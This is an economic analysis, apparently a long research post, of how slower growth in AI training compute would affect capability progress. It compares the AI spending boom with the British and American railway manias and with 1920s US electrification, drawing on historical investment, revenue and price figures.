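Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in 2022, when it expected growth in training compute to slow to below its old rate of doubling every 20 months. The calculation above gives a slightly faster pace because chips have improved unusually quickly since then. If performance per dollar returned to its longer-run growth of about 1.3× a year, compute would double every 28 months.

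Spending growth could slow gradually. If OpenAI's spending grows about 45% a year, as its plans to 2030 imply, its compute will grow about 2.2-fold a year at the current rate of chip improvement. Budgets could also peak and then fall, in which case compute might stop growing for several years.

Faster economic growth affects compute much more once spending has reached its ceiling. If GDP grew 30% a year, compute would grow 1.9× a year instead of 1.5×, and the difference would compound for as long as GDP kept growing that fast.

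### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how such a slowdown would affect AI models' abilities. They measured ability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a human about an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months.

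The researchers assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A. Better algorithms let a developer get the same result with less compute. With growth measured in logarithms, this gives:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage rise in time horizon for each 1% rise in compute. Improving the algorithms takes experiments, which use compute of their own, E. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

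dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that further improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the result is:

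growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

If growth in compute falls by half, so does growth in the time horizon.

The researchers estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stayed on its old trend. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

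To test part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share algorithms, so differences between them should mainly reflect compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with γ at about 0.45, but the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for this flattening lengthened the delays, from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

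The test supports the link between compute and ability when algorithms stay the same, but it doesn't show whether better algorithms need more compute. The historical record can't show this either, because compute, research staff and time all increased together, much as time and cumulative production did in the records behind Moore's and Wright's laws.

This assumption matters a lot after the bend. From the same data, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5× a year, with a 95% range of 1.9× to 37×. The table applies their model to the slowdown calculated above, using training compute as a proxy for all research compute.

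| | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 5× | 3.5× | 7 months |
| After the bend, algorithms unaffected | 1.5× | 3.5× | 12 months |
| After the bend, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.5× | 1.4× | 26 months |

Whitfill and colleagues assume the last row. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But their model excludes the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to keep speeding it up without more compute. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham have since written an article, listed in METR's *Notes* and dated July 2026, about whether AI's contribution to AI research could make progress accelerate by itself.

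In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a laboratory with half the compute could keep up its pace if AI increased its research labour by about 76%. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50% once one counts the extra compute that Anthropic would have bought to make use of faster researchers. On that view, AI can replace some of the missing compute, but limits on compute would still slow research considerably.

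### Evidence from 2026

Some recent progress has been much faster than growth in compute alone would suggest. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, which OpenAI tested on its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

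OpenAI's spending on compute did not start growing seven times as fast in February. If the new pace came from better algorithms, especially ones that AI helped find, progress might depend less on budgets than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply all the research accumulated in that time at once and use compute it already had. The break would then be a one-time catch-up. Averaged over the years since late 2022, the whole improvement is a fall of about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate instead of seven times. A few months of data from one company are too little to choose between the two explanations.

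Loss also measures only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained this way to reason at length before answering. Models without this training gained 6 points a year. The new method therefore more than doubled the pace of improvement while training compute stayed close to its existing trend, although reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question.

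The cost of using AI at a fixed level of ability is falling faster still. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.5. The remaining factor of nearly 9 comes from smaller models, more efficient software, lower profit margins and other changes. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another, and an earlier Epoch AI range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

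These figures cover the cost of running models with existing abilities, so they do not show how quickly the best models would improve on a fixed budget. They do suggest that existing abilities would keep spreading after training budgets stopped outgrowing the economy. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the most capable models overall.

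Falling prices also make it harder for AI companies to fund their spending. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold in a year, a company selling only that ability has to sell 13 times as much to earn the same revenue. Epoch AI expects this to push companies to keep developing better models, and they would have to do so even after their budgets stopped growing faster than GDP.

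## Railway booms in Britain and the United States

AI spending is still growing, so its own history cannot show how such a trend ends. The British railway boom of the 1840s is a complete example. Investment grew almost ninefold between 1844 and 1847, reached 7.3% of GDP, and then fell by more than three quarters in four years.

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives the figures below. Parliament had to approve each new line because railway companies needed the legal power to make landowners sell. The miles Parliament authorised measure how much promoters planned to build, and investment measures how much they spent. The GDP shares are derived from Odlyzko's data.

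| Year | Miles authorised | Investment | Share of GDP | Railway revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | £4.5 million |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | £5.0 million |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | £6.1 million |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | £7.5 million |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | £8.4 million |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | £9.8 million |
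| 1849 | Few | £24.8 million | 4.2% | £11.4 million |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | £12.7 million |

British railway investment grew about 2.4× a year from 1844 to 1846. At that rate it would have reached £180 million in 1848, or 31% of GDP, but the actual figure was less than a fifth of that. Revenue was as large as investment in 1844 but only 19% of it in 1847, so the builders depended almost entirely on new money from shareholders.

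Estimates of the boom's size differ widely because some cover one year and others the whole episode. The 7.3% figure is for 1847 alone. Investment from 1845 to 1850 totalled £158 million, which is 4.6% of those six years' combined GDP but 28% of one average year's. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, puts the total at the equivalent of $4–5 trillion for the modern United States, while the peak year alone comes to about $1.1 trillion. Only the yearly shares are comparable with a yearly figure such as the hyperscalers' 2.4% of US GDP.

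### Why spending peaked two years after share prices

British railway share prices peaked in July 1845 and had fallen 64% by October 1849. Investment kept rising for two years after the peak, mainly because lines took a long time to plan and build. Promoters had to submit their plans by the end of November for Parliament to consider them the following year. Work usually began about a year after approval and took several more years. The excitement of autumn 1845 therefore led to record authorisations in 1846 and record spending in 1847.

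Investors paid for shares in instalments, which also helped sustain railway spending. Odlyzko (2010) explains in *This time is different* that the buyer of a £50 share might put down only £2. The company then "called" for another £3 or £5 every few months as it built the line. Shareholders who refused to pay could lose their shares or face a lawsuit. Much of the spending in 1847 and 1848 therefore came from promises investors had made when they were far more hopeful.

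Shareholders could still vote to abandon a line, and by the early 1850s companies had built only about half of the 8,000 miles authorised from 1844 to 1846. But once a company had spent most of the money, it often made sense to finish, and each decision to continue could be sensible even if the whole project lost money. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a line costs £1 million and will earn a profit of £30,000 a year, a poor return of 3%. If the company has already spent £600,000, the remaining £400,000 will earn 7.5%, while an unfinished line earns nothing.

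Tight credit slowed railway building in 1847, although Odlyzko thinks that autumn's financial panic had little effect on railway investment. A report from the period estimated that companies would have spent about £64 million that year, nearly 50% more than they did, if they had not had unusual trouble raising capital.

### How the traffic forecasts failed

Promoters had to persuade Parliament that people would use a new line, so they hired specialists called traffic takers. Observers stood at points along the roads day and night for two weeks and counted coaches. The traffic takers typically estimated ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse one, then doubled the total to allow for new travellers. For goods, they counted what already moved by road along the route and assumed no increase.

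This simple method worked surprisingly well in the 1830s. Six railways planned in 1836 earned 80% of their forecast revenue in 1843, and Odlyzko estimates that by 1845 the forecasts were accurate to within 5% or 10%. Several mistakes had cancelled each other out. Promoters expected most passengers to travel the full length of a line, but far more people than they predicted made much shorter trips. The traffic takers also assumed that traffic would jump once and then stay level, but it kept growing.

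Investors drew the wrong lesson from this success. In 1845 the Midland Railway carried 1.81 million passengers, more than three times the 551,000 forecast for the lines that had merged to form it. Railway supporters used passenger counts like this to argue that traffic always beat the forecasts, although revenue had only roughly matched them. The science writer Dionysius Lardner helped spread the idea by telling a scientific meeting in 1836 that railways quadrupled the number of travellers. Investors came to treat the traffic takers' forecasts as a safe minimum and hoped for dividends of about 10% when the forecasts implied only 7%.

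Odlyzko finds that revenue on the new lines was 30% to 40% below forecast, construction cost about 50% more than planned, and running costs took half of revenue instead of the forecast 40%. The table applies these forecasting errors to a line with a planned cost of £100, using 35% for the revenue shortfall.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £100 | £150 |
| Yearly revenue | £11.40 | £7.40 |
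| Yearly running costs | £4.40 | £3.70 |
| Yearly profit | £7.00 | £3.70 |
| Return on capital | 7% | 2.5% |

British government bonds paid about 3% with almost no risk. Either the cost overrun or the revenue shortfall alone would have left a return of 4% to 5%, which would have been disappointing but not ruinous.

Revenue fell short largely because companies were building so many lines at once. If three companies planned routes to the same town, each could count the same coach passengers as its own future customers. The promoters of a line to Harrogate, in Yorkshire, had forecast revenue of £20,000 a year. The York and North Midland Railway built the line for four times the original estimate. It took in only £10,557 because two other lines also reached the town.

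The same company quickly ran out of good routes. A committee of its shareholders calculated that lines authorised before 1845 were earning 7.65%, those authorised in 1845 4.15%, and those authorised in 1846 0.07%. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned some of its shares, which were issued at £50, rose to £120, and were worth £20 by late 1849.

Construction did not get cheaper with practice either. Engineers estimated that the new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile, citing better machinery and a decade of experience. The lines cost over £30,000 a mile, about the same as in the 1830s. One reason was that the spending boom had companies competing for the same workers and iron, which raised the cost of each mile.

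### A check that investors could have made

Odlyzko argues that anyone could have predicted the losses from public figures and some arithmetic. By August 1846, companies had authority to raise at least £217 million for lines that were open or planned, and enthusiasts talked of a network that would cost £400 million. To pay 10% on £200–400 million, the railways needed yearly profits of £20–40 million. If running costs took a third of revenue, as optimists hoped, revenue had to grow from £6 million in 1845 to £30–60 million by about 1851.

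The traffic takers' own method gave a much lower total. The government taxed coaches by their capacity, so it had good records of how many seats were on the roads, and a well-known reference book had published the totals. Odlyzko applies the method to the whole country:

1. In 1834, coaches in England and Wales had licences for about 597 million seat-miles a year.
2. About 60% of the seats were full, which gives 358 million passenger-miles.
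3. Doubling this for the railway gives 717 million.
4. At the usual two pence a mile, with 240 pence to the pound, passengers would pay £6 million.
5. Goods earned about 56% as much as passengers, which adds roughly £3 million.

Including Scottish coaches would raise the total a little, but the planned railways did not cover every coach route, so Odlyzko keeps the total at £9 million. The forecasts for the individual lines implied a total of about £24 million. They could not all be right, and most likely they counted the same travellers several times.

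Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, 60% above the supposed limit of £9 million, because the method ignored economic growth. The calculation still shows that the forecasts contradicted each other, and even the actual revenue was less than half of what investors needed. But nobody was responsible for making such a calculation. A shareholder studied one line at a time, and each line's forecast could look reasonable by itself. Hardly anyone in that period wrote down a national total, so the £60 million is Odlyzko's reconstruction of what investors must have been assuming.

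Evidence from another historian, Gareth Campbell, makes the investors look less foolish. Campbell, whose work Odlyzko cites, found that dividends on 52 established railways rose from 4.3% in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, so investors who judged railways by their dividends saw good news for two years after share prices had peaked. These dividends were misleading because companies kept separate accounts for their extensions. Arnold and McCartney, who counted all the shareholders' capital, found that the return had peaked at 5.07% in 1844 and slipped to 4.67% in 1845. On this evidence, investors relied on real dividend figures that left out the lines they were paying for. Odlyzko puts more weight on a shared delusion about demand, but the two explanations are compatible, since high dividends would have made the delusion easier to believe.

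### The 1830s boom, which paid

A similar boom ten years earlier had looked just as reckless. Investors rushed into railway shares in 1835 and 1836, and prices then collapsed. The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that it seemed absurd to think the Great Western and the London and Southampton, two of the lines planned from London, could both make a profit.

Construction continued through a depression and two financial crises. Yearly investment more than tripled after the boom in shares, from £3.3 million in 1836 to £11 million (about 2% of GDP) in 1839. By January 1840, shareholders had put £18 million into a large group of lines that the market valued at only £14.9 million. Some shareholders paid others to take their shares to avoid future calls for capital.

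By 1845 most of these railways were paying reasonable dividends, including both lines that Mill had doubted. Someone who bought one £50 share in the London and Southampton and took up every later offer of new shares would have paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843. The holding was then worth £172, and in late 1844 it paid dividends at a rate of 9.7% a year on the money invested. The London and Southampton was one of the better lines. The six railways planned in 1836 had promised an average return of 10.3% but earned 4.5% in 1843.

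| | 1830s boom | 1840s boom |
|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly investment | £11.0 million (1839) | £43.9 million (1847) |
| Share of GDP that year | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Construction cost compared with estimate | About 2× | About 1.5× |
| Revenue compared with forecast | 80% in 1843, close to 100% by 1845 | 60% to 70% |
| Return promised | 10% to 15% | About 7% |

Cost overruns were worse in the 1830s, but the promised returns were so high that investors could receive only half of them and still do better than with government bonds. The earlier companies also had the best routes, such as London to Birmingham, with little competition. The second boom started with lower promised returns and largely added branches and rival lines.

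Investors in the 1840s knew this history well. *The Economist* observed in early 1845 that railways were the only schemes from the speculation of 1835–36 to have survived without disastrous losses. People who had sold in the slump had missed the recovery, so when prices fell again after 1845, holding on seemed wise. Many blamed the fall on the burden of calls and expected prices to recover once construction ended. In both decades prices collapsed and heavy spending continued for years, and investors could not distinguish the two cases until the finished lines produced revenue.

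### Why the critics had little effect

The second boom had powerful opponents, but most questioned whether Britain could afford the railways, not whether the railways would be profitable. In July 1845, *The Times* demanded to know where all the money would come from. James Wilson, the editor of *The Economist*, estimated that the country saved about £60 million a year for all new investment. Critics generally thought railways could safely take £20–30 million of it.

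Investment averaged £33 million a year from 1846 to 1849, only slightly above that range, and it still ruined many shareholders. The critics had concentrated on whether the economy could support the spending. It nearly could, but passengers and freight customers would not pay enough to justify it.

James Morrison, a member of Parliament and one of the richest people in the world, made the investment sound even more attractive. He feared that railways would become monopolies and charge too much, and wanted to limit their profits to 6% or 7%. Investors could easily conclude that railways would otherwise earn more than that. In 1846 Morrison predicted that railway profits might reach £28 million a year within 20 or 30 years, and they did so in 1875. His forecast was remarkably good, but investors were counting on profits of about that size by 1851.

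Lardner, who had helped to create the myth about traffic, came closest to exposing it. In a survey of the industry published in October 1846, he calculated that 9,000 miles of railway would need revenue of £27 million a year just to earn 5%, and that the number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. His warning could still have influenced nearly three quarters of the boom's total investment, which had yet to be made.

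The passage had almost no effect. It took up about 200 words of a 25,000-word article, and Lardner did not tell readers that they were likely to lose money. Reviewers mostly wrote about other parts of the survey. Several also recognised Lardner as the anonymous author, and his reputation was poor. Shortly before steamships crossed the Atlantic, he had publicly doubted that they could, and in 1840 he had run away with another man's wife.

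Knowing about past bubbles did not help much either. In 1841 Charles Mackay had published *Extraordinary Popular Delusions*, still the most famous book on the subject. Odlyzko found that in October 1845 Mackay, by then a newspaper editor in Glasgow, assured readers that railways were nothing like the South Sea Bubble of 1720 because their foundation was "broad and secure". Mackay was right that railways were useful, but their shares were not worth buying for that reason alone.

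### The American boom that ended in 1873

The American railway network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, puts peak spending at $400 million a year in the early 1870s, or nearly 5% of GDP. As in Britain, companies built competing lines along the same routes and laid much of the track in thinly populated states with little traffic. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends.

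The American boom ended more suddenly because it was financed differently. British shareholders had promised most of the money in advance. American companies raised more than three quarters of theirs by selling bonds, so they had to keep finding new lenders and pay interest whether or not the trains were full.

The banker Jay Cooke had agreed to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a planned line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. War between France and Prussia in 1870 disrupted the European markets where railways had raised much of their money. By the start of 1873 Cooke had sold only $14 million of bonds, and the company had laid less than a third of the track. To keep the work going, Cooke lent the railway funds from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw their money at any time.

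On 18 September 1873 the large New York banks refused to lend Cooke's bank any more, and it closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest and construction of new lines had almost ceased. British railway investment was still at 5.7% of GDP three years after share prices peaked. Spending that depends on new loans can evidently stop much faster than spending that investors have already promised to fund.

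The crash delayed the growth of the American network by about five years. Two more construction booms peaked in 1881 and 1893, and both ended in busts. Ahamed calls them "mini-booms", but also estimates that construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP over the 1870s and 1880s. Building had nearly stopped in the mid-1870s, so later spending must have been heavy to produce that average. As the economy grew, a smaller share of GDP could also pay for more track.

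### What happened to fares and freight rates

Before railways, the price of coal could double within a dozen miles of the mine, even where the roads were good. Trains carried goods for much less than horse-drawn wagons did, and passengers paid considerably less per mile than on a coach. By the mid-1840s most railways charged less than the maximum Parliament allowed. The average fare then fell further, largely because more people travelled third class.

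These details show that prices fell, but not how fast, or whether the boom made them fall faster. Profits give a rough idea of how much customers gained at shareholders' expense. In 1860, British railways had revenue of £26.4 million on £348 million of invested capital. If running costs took half of revenue, as Odlyzko estimates for the lines of the 1840s, the return was 3.8%. To give investors the 7% that the traffic takers had promised, customers would have had to pay about £11 million, or 42%, more. The calculation is crude, because higher prices would have reduced traffic and wasteful construction had inflated the capital. Still, the low returns meant that customers were paying far less than investors had planned to charge.

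Some of the money shareholders lost went not to the public but to landowners, who sold at high prices, and to lawyers and contractors, who earned large fees. Holders of bonds and preference shares, which were paid before ordinary shares, almost always did well.

### Whether the losses bought a public benefit

Many people now argue that bubbles are worthwhile because they leave useful infrastructure behind. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, gives the economic case. Competitors copy a successful idea, prices fall, and most of the benefit goes to customers. Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If railways were similar, investors could have lost heavily while society gained much more.

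But Nordhaus's figure is an average for innovation in general, so it is weak evidence about lines that companies built during a mania. William Quinn, who wrote a history of financial bubbles with John Turner, told Harford that paying for railways through a bubble left Britain with a very inefficient network, which has caused problems ever since. Much of continental Europe planned its railways centrally instead. Odlyzko told Harford that the 1830s boom was a success for investors who persevered, but that it was debatable whether the social gains from a third British boom, in the 1860s, exceeded the private losses.

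Without the boom, Britain would almost certainly still have built most of the useful lines eventually. In 1845 the writer William Aytoun published a satire about a worthless railway through an empty Scottish valley, and by 1894 the valley that readers took to be its setting had two real railways. The national network grew to about 24,000 miles by the early 1920s, roughly what enthusiasts in the 1840s had expected within a few years. The benefit of the boom was therefore that Britain got some lines years earlier, which has to be weighed against the duplicated routes and whatever else investors might have done with the money.

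The wider financial damage also varied. Quinn says a bubble's collapse does limited harm when banks stay out of it, and gives the 1840s as an example. That seems right compared with the United States in 1873, where a bank's failure turned one railway's problems into a national crisis. But the British panic of 1847 was also severe. The government had to tell the Bank of England to break the law and lend more freely, and many people at the time partly blamed railway spending.

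The strongest argument for a lasting benefit is that the lines stayed in use long enough for demand to catch up. Revenue per mile fell from about £2,500 in 1845 to £1,830 in 1848 as new lines opened with little traffic. It was back to £2,500 by 1856, even though the network was more than three times as long. By 1905 British and Irish railways earned £109 million a year, or 6% of GDP. The investors of the 1840s were wrong mainly about the timing. Their track and embankments were still usable when demand grew, whereas a computer chip loses much of its value within a few years.

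## Electrification in the United States, 1880s to 1930s

American electric utilities also had an investment boom, in the 1920s, followed by a wave of bankruptcies. But electricity had been getting cheaper for decades, and sales recovered from the crash long before investment did.

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York opened in September 1882 with 59 customers, who paid about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy that a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour. Households paid just under 17 cents per kWh at the start of the 20th century and 6.3 cents in 1929. Adjusted for consumer prices, the price fell by between 5% and 6% a year over those three decades.

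According to the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, Americans used 6 billion kWh in 1902 and 118 billion in 1929, an increase of 11.6% a year. Private utilities' yearly investment in plant grew from $82 million to $699 million over the same period, or 8.3% a year. Electricity use therefore grew faster than investment, even before adjusting for inflation.

### Why electricity got cheaper

Pearl Street burned about ten pounds of coal for each kWh. A station's thermal efficiency is the share of its fuel's energy that becomes electricity. One kWh equals 3,412 British thermal units (Btu), so the efficiency is 3,412 divided by the Btu in the fuel burned per kWh.

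| Year | Fuel burned per kWh | Thermal efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1882 (Pearl Street) | 138,000 Btu | 2.5% |
| 1902 (US average) | 92,500 Btu | 3.7% |
| 1932 (US average) | 20,700 Btu | 16.5% |
| 1941 (US average) | 18,600 Btu | 18.3% |

Much of this gain came from the steam turbine. Older steam engines pushed pistons back and forth, while a turbine spins continuously, so engineers could make it far larger and run it on hotter steam at higher pressure. A large turbine also costs less per kilowatt than a small one and needs few extra workers. Gould (1946), in *Electric Light and Power*, dates most of the improvement in fuel efficiency to the years from 1912 to 1932.

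Utilities also learned to keep their machines in use for more of the day. Electricity was hard to store, so a company needed enough plant to meet demand in its peak hour, and that plant cost the same whether or not it ran for the rest of the day. The load factor is average output divided by peak output. Suppose a kilowatt of plant costs its owner $24 a year in interest, profit and wear (an invented figure). At a load factor of 10%, it produces 876 kWh a year, at a capital cost of 2.7 cents per kWh. At 40%, the capital cost falls to 0.7 cents per kWh.

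The early stations mostly supplied lighting, so many ran only in the evening. To use their plants during the day, companies offered cheap power to factories and street railways. Some also tried daytime service for homes, starting with Tuesdays, the traditional ironing day. Serving a mix of customers reduces the capacity needed because their demand peaks at different times. If homes need at most 1,000 kilowatts in the evening and a factory needs 1,000 during the day, their combined peak might be 1,200, so one 1,200-kilowatt station can replace two 1,000-kilowatt stations.

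Gould found that lighting's share of utilities' revenue fell from 85% in 1902 to 61% in 1917, while the share from industrial power rose from 12% to 34%. By 1917 the average price was 5.5 cents per kWh for lighting, 1.2 cents for industrial power and 0.8 cents for railways. Prices differed partly because it cost less to serve large customers when demand was low, although people disputed whether household rates were fair.

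High-voltage lines let one station reach a wider mix of customers. By 1912, lines of 100,000 volts were common, though 10,000 or 15,000 had seemed extreme a few years before. This reach favoured a single large supplier in each area. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate utilities in 1907, and more than 20 other states soon did the same. The companies generally kept a local monopoly but needed the state's approval for their prices.

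### Why factories were slow to benefit

Factories eventually became the utilities' largest market, but at first electricity did little to raise factory productivity. The economic historian Paul David explained why in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to History News Network's summary, electric light bulbs were available by 1879, yet an observer in 1900 would have seen little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

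A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one large engine through shafts and belts, so builders stacked the machines on several floors around the engine. The belts all ran at the same speed. Many owners first electrified by replacing the engine with one big motor and changing almost nothing else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Buteau writes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that factories could then do without the heavy overhead shafts, move into lighter single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work.

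That meant a new building. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David, who attributes the delay largely to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Electric motors provided 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929, according to Gould's figures. David puts the halfway point slightly later, in the 1920s.

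Productivity accelerated only near the end of electrification. Economists usually measure it as multifactor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of labour and capital. In manufacturing it grew about 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, and 13 of the 14 main industry groups improved faster than in the previous decade. Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, attributes 83% of the private non-farm economy's productivity growth in the 1920s to manufacturing.

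In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Gavin Wright argue that the new kind of factory saved buildings and equipment as well as labour, but they do not regard electric motors as the whole explanation for the productivity gains. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer made new estimates, according to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *What was 19th and early 20th century TFP?* (2016). They agree that productivity growth was "yeasty", meaning spread over many industries, but conclude that electricity's role as a general-purpose technology does not account for this. The timing fits David's explanation, but many other things about American factories changed after the First World War.

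The delay could have ruined investors in power stations if factories had been their only customers. But lighting paid for the early stations, and utilities with two decades of lighting revenue were well placed to wait for industrial customers and add capacity as they arrived.

Investors in generation who waited for factories to improve earned a return on a growing volume of cheap electricity, but most of the benefit from better factories went to manufacturers, workers and consumers. A manufacturer that redesigned its factory and doubled its output per worker still paid only about a cent per kWh. State commissions reviewed the rates, and a large factory that disliked the price could generate its own power. In 1899 factories generated the power for more than three fifths of their electric motor capacity. By 1929 they bought the power for 64% of it, because utilities had become cheaper.

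### The boom of the 1920s

Private utilities' investment nearly tripled from $271 million in 1921 to a peak of $792 million in 1924. It was about 0.9% of the country's output in 1924 and about 0.7% in 1929. Including land and publicly owned plant would raise these shares by roughly 15%. Claims that electrification took several per cent of GDP must include other spending. Ahamed, for example, describes a single investment surge in the 1920s that included cars and housing.

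After 1924, yearly investment stayed between $650 million and $770 million until 1930. Electricity sales grew 70% between 1924 and 1929, and the value of the plant, after depreciation and at constant prices, grew by about two thirds between the start of 1924 and the start of 1930. So the companies were not building far ahead of demand, at least by the standard of their recent growth.

The financial boom was much less restrained. It centred on holding companies, which own shares in other companies and often produce nothing themselves. Their best-known promoter was Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, who had built up the Chicago electricity business. A holding company could raise money for small local utilities and connect them into larger systems, which had engineering benefits. It could also control a great deal of property with very little of its owners' money.

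In a hypothetical example, an operating company has $100 million of plant, paid for with $50 million of bonds at 5%, $25 million of preferred shares at 6% and $25 million of ordinary shares, which carry the votes. A holding company buys half the ordinary shares for $12.5 million, which it raises with the same mix of bonds and shares. Its own ordinary shares are then worth $3.1 million, and a promoter can control the $100 million of plant by buying half of them for $1.6 million.

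| | Normal year | Operating earnings down 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Operating company's earnings | $8.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Left after its bonds and preferred shares | $4.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Holding company's half | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Left after the holding company's own bonds and preferred shares | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |

A 25% fall in the operating company's earnings becomes a 67% fall at the top of the pyramid. After a 42% fall, the holding company cannot pay the interest on its bonds, though the operating company still pays all its own. A second holding company on top of the first would default after a fall of only 36%, and some real pyramids had ten layers.

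Holding companies also charged their subsidiaries for management and other services. The average household price of electricity fell from 7.0 cents in 1926 to 6.3 cents in 1929, so these fees more likely kept it from falling faster than made it rise. The encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act* claims instead that the fees made rates rise in the 1920s while production costs fell. Companies also inflated the recorded value of their plant, which could justify higher rates and more borrowing. Federal investigators found that such write-ups made up 18% of the book value of the 91 operating companies they examined.

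### Collapse and reform

By 1932, three groups controlled nearly half of American electricity generation. One of them, Insull's, failed that year. The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* counts 53 utility holding companies, with $1.7 billion of securities, that went into receivership or bankruptcy after the stock market crash. Another 23 missed interest payments on more than $500 million of securities. Insull left the country, later stood trial for fraud and was acquitted, according to EBSCO.

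Most of the failed companies owned shares rather than generators, so the power stations kept running. Utilities' total revenue, calculated from Gould's figures for sales and prices, fell only 12% between 1930 and 1933, from $1.99 billion to $1.75 billion, while the dollar value of national output fell by well over a third. That moderate fall in revenue was enough to ruin companies that had borrowed against the profits other companies had left after paying their own lenders.

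State commissions could regulate a local utility's rates but had little power over a holding company with subsidiaries in many states. In August 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reorganise these holding companies. A companion law gave federal regulators authority over wholesale electricity sales between states. *From Insull to Enron* (2005) also connects the general securities laws of 1933 and 1934 to the collapse of Insull's companies.

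### Investment and prices after 1929

The table shows private investment, the industry's total sales and the average household price. The last column converts that price to 1929 dollars using the official consumer price index.

| Year | Investment | Sales (billion kWh) | Household price per kWh | In 1929 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | $670 million | 56 | 7.0¢ | 6.8¢ |
| 1929 | $699 million | 75 | 6.3¢ | 6.3¢ |
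| 1930 | $769 million | 75 | 6.0¢ | 6.2¢ |
| 1933 | $129 million | 66 | 5.5¢ | 7.3¢ |
| 1935 | $187 million | 78 | 5.0¢ | 6.2¢ |
| 1937 | $454 million | 99 | 4.4¢ | 5.2¢ |
| 1941 | $591 million | 139 | 3.7¢ | 4.3¢ |

Investment fell 83% in three years. It did not regain its 1924 level until 1947, or 1948 after adjusting for construction costs. In the 1930s, 95% of private utilities' spending went to replacing plant that was wearing out. Federal and other public projects filled part of the gap, providing half of all new generating capacity between 1933 and 1941.

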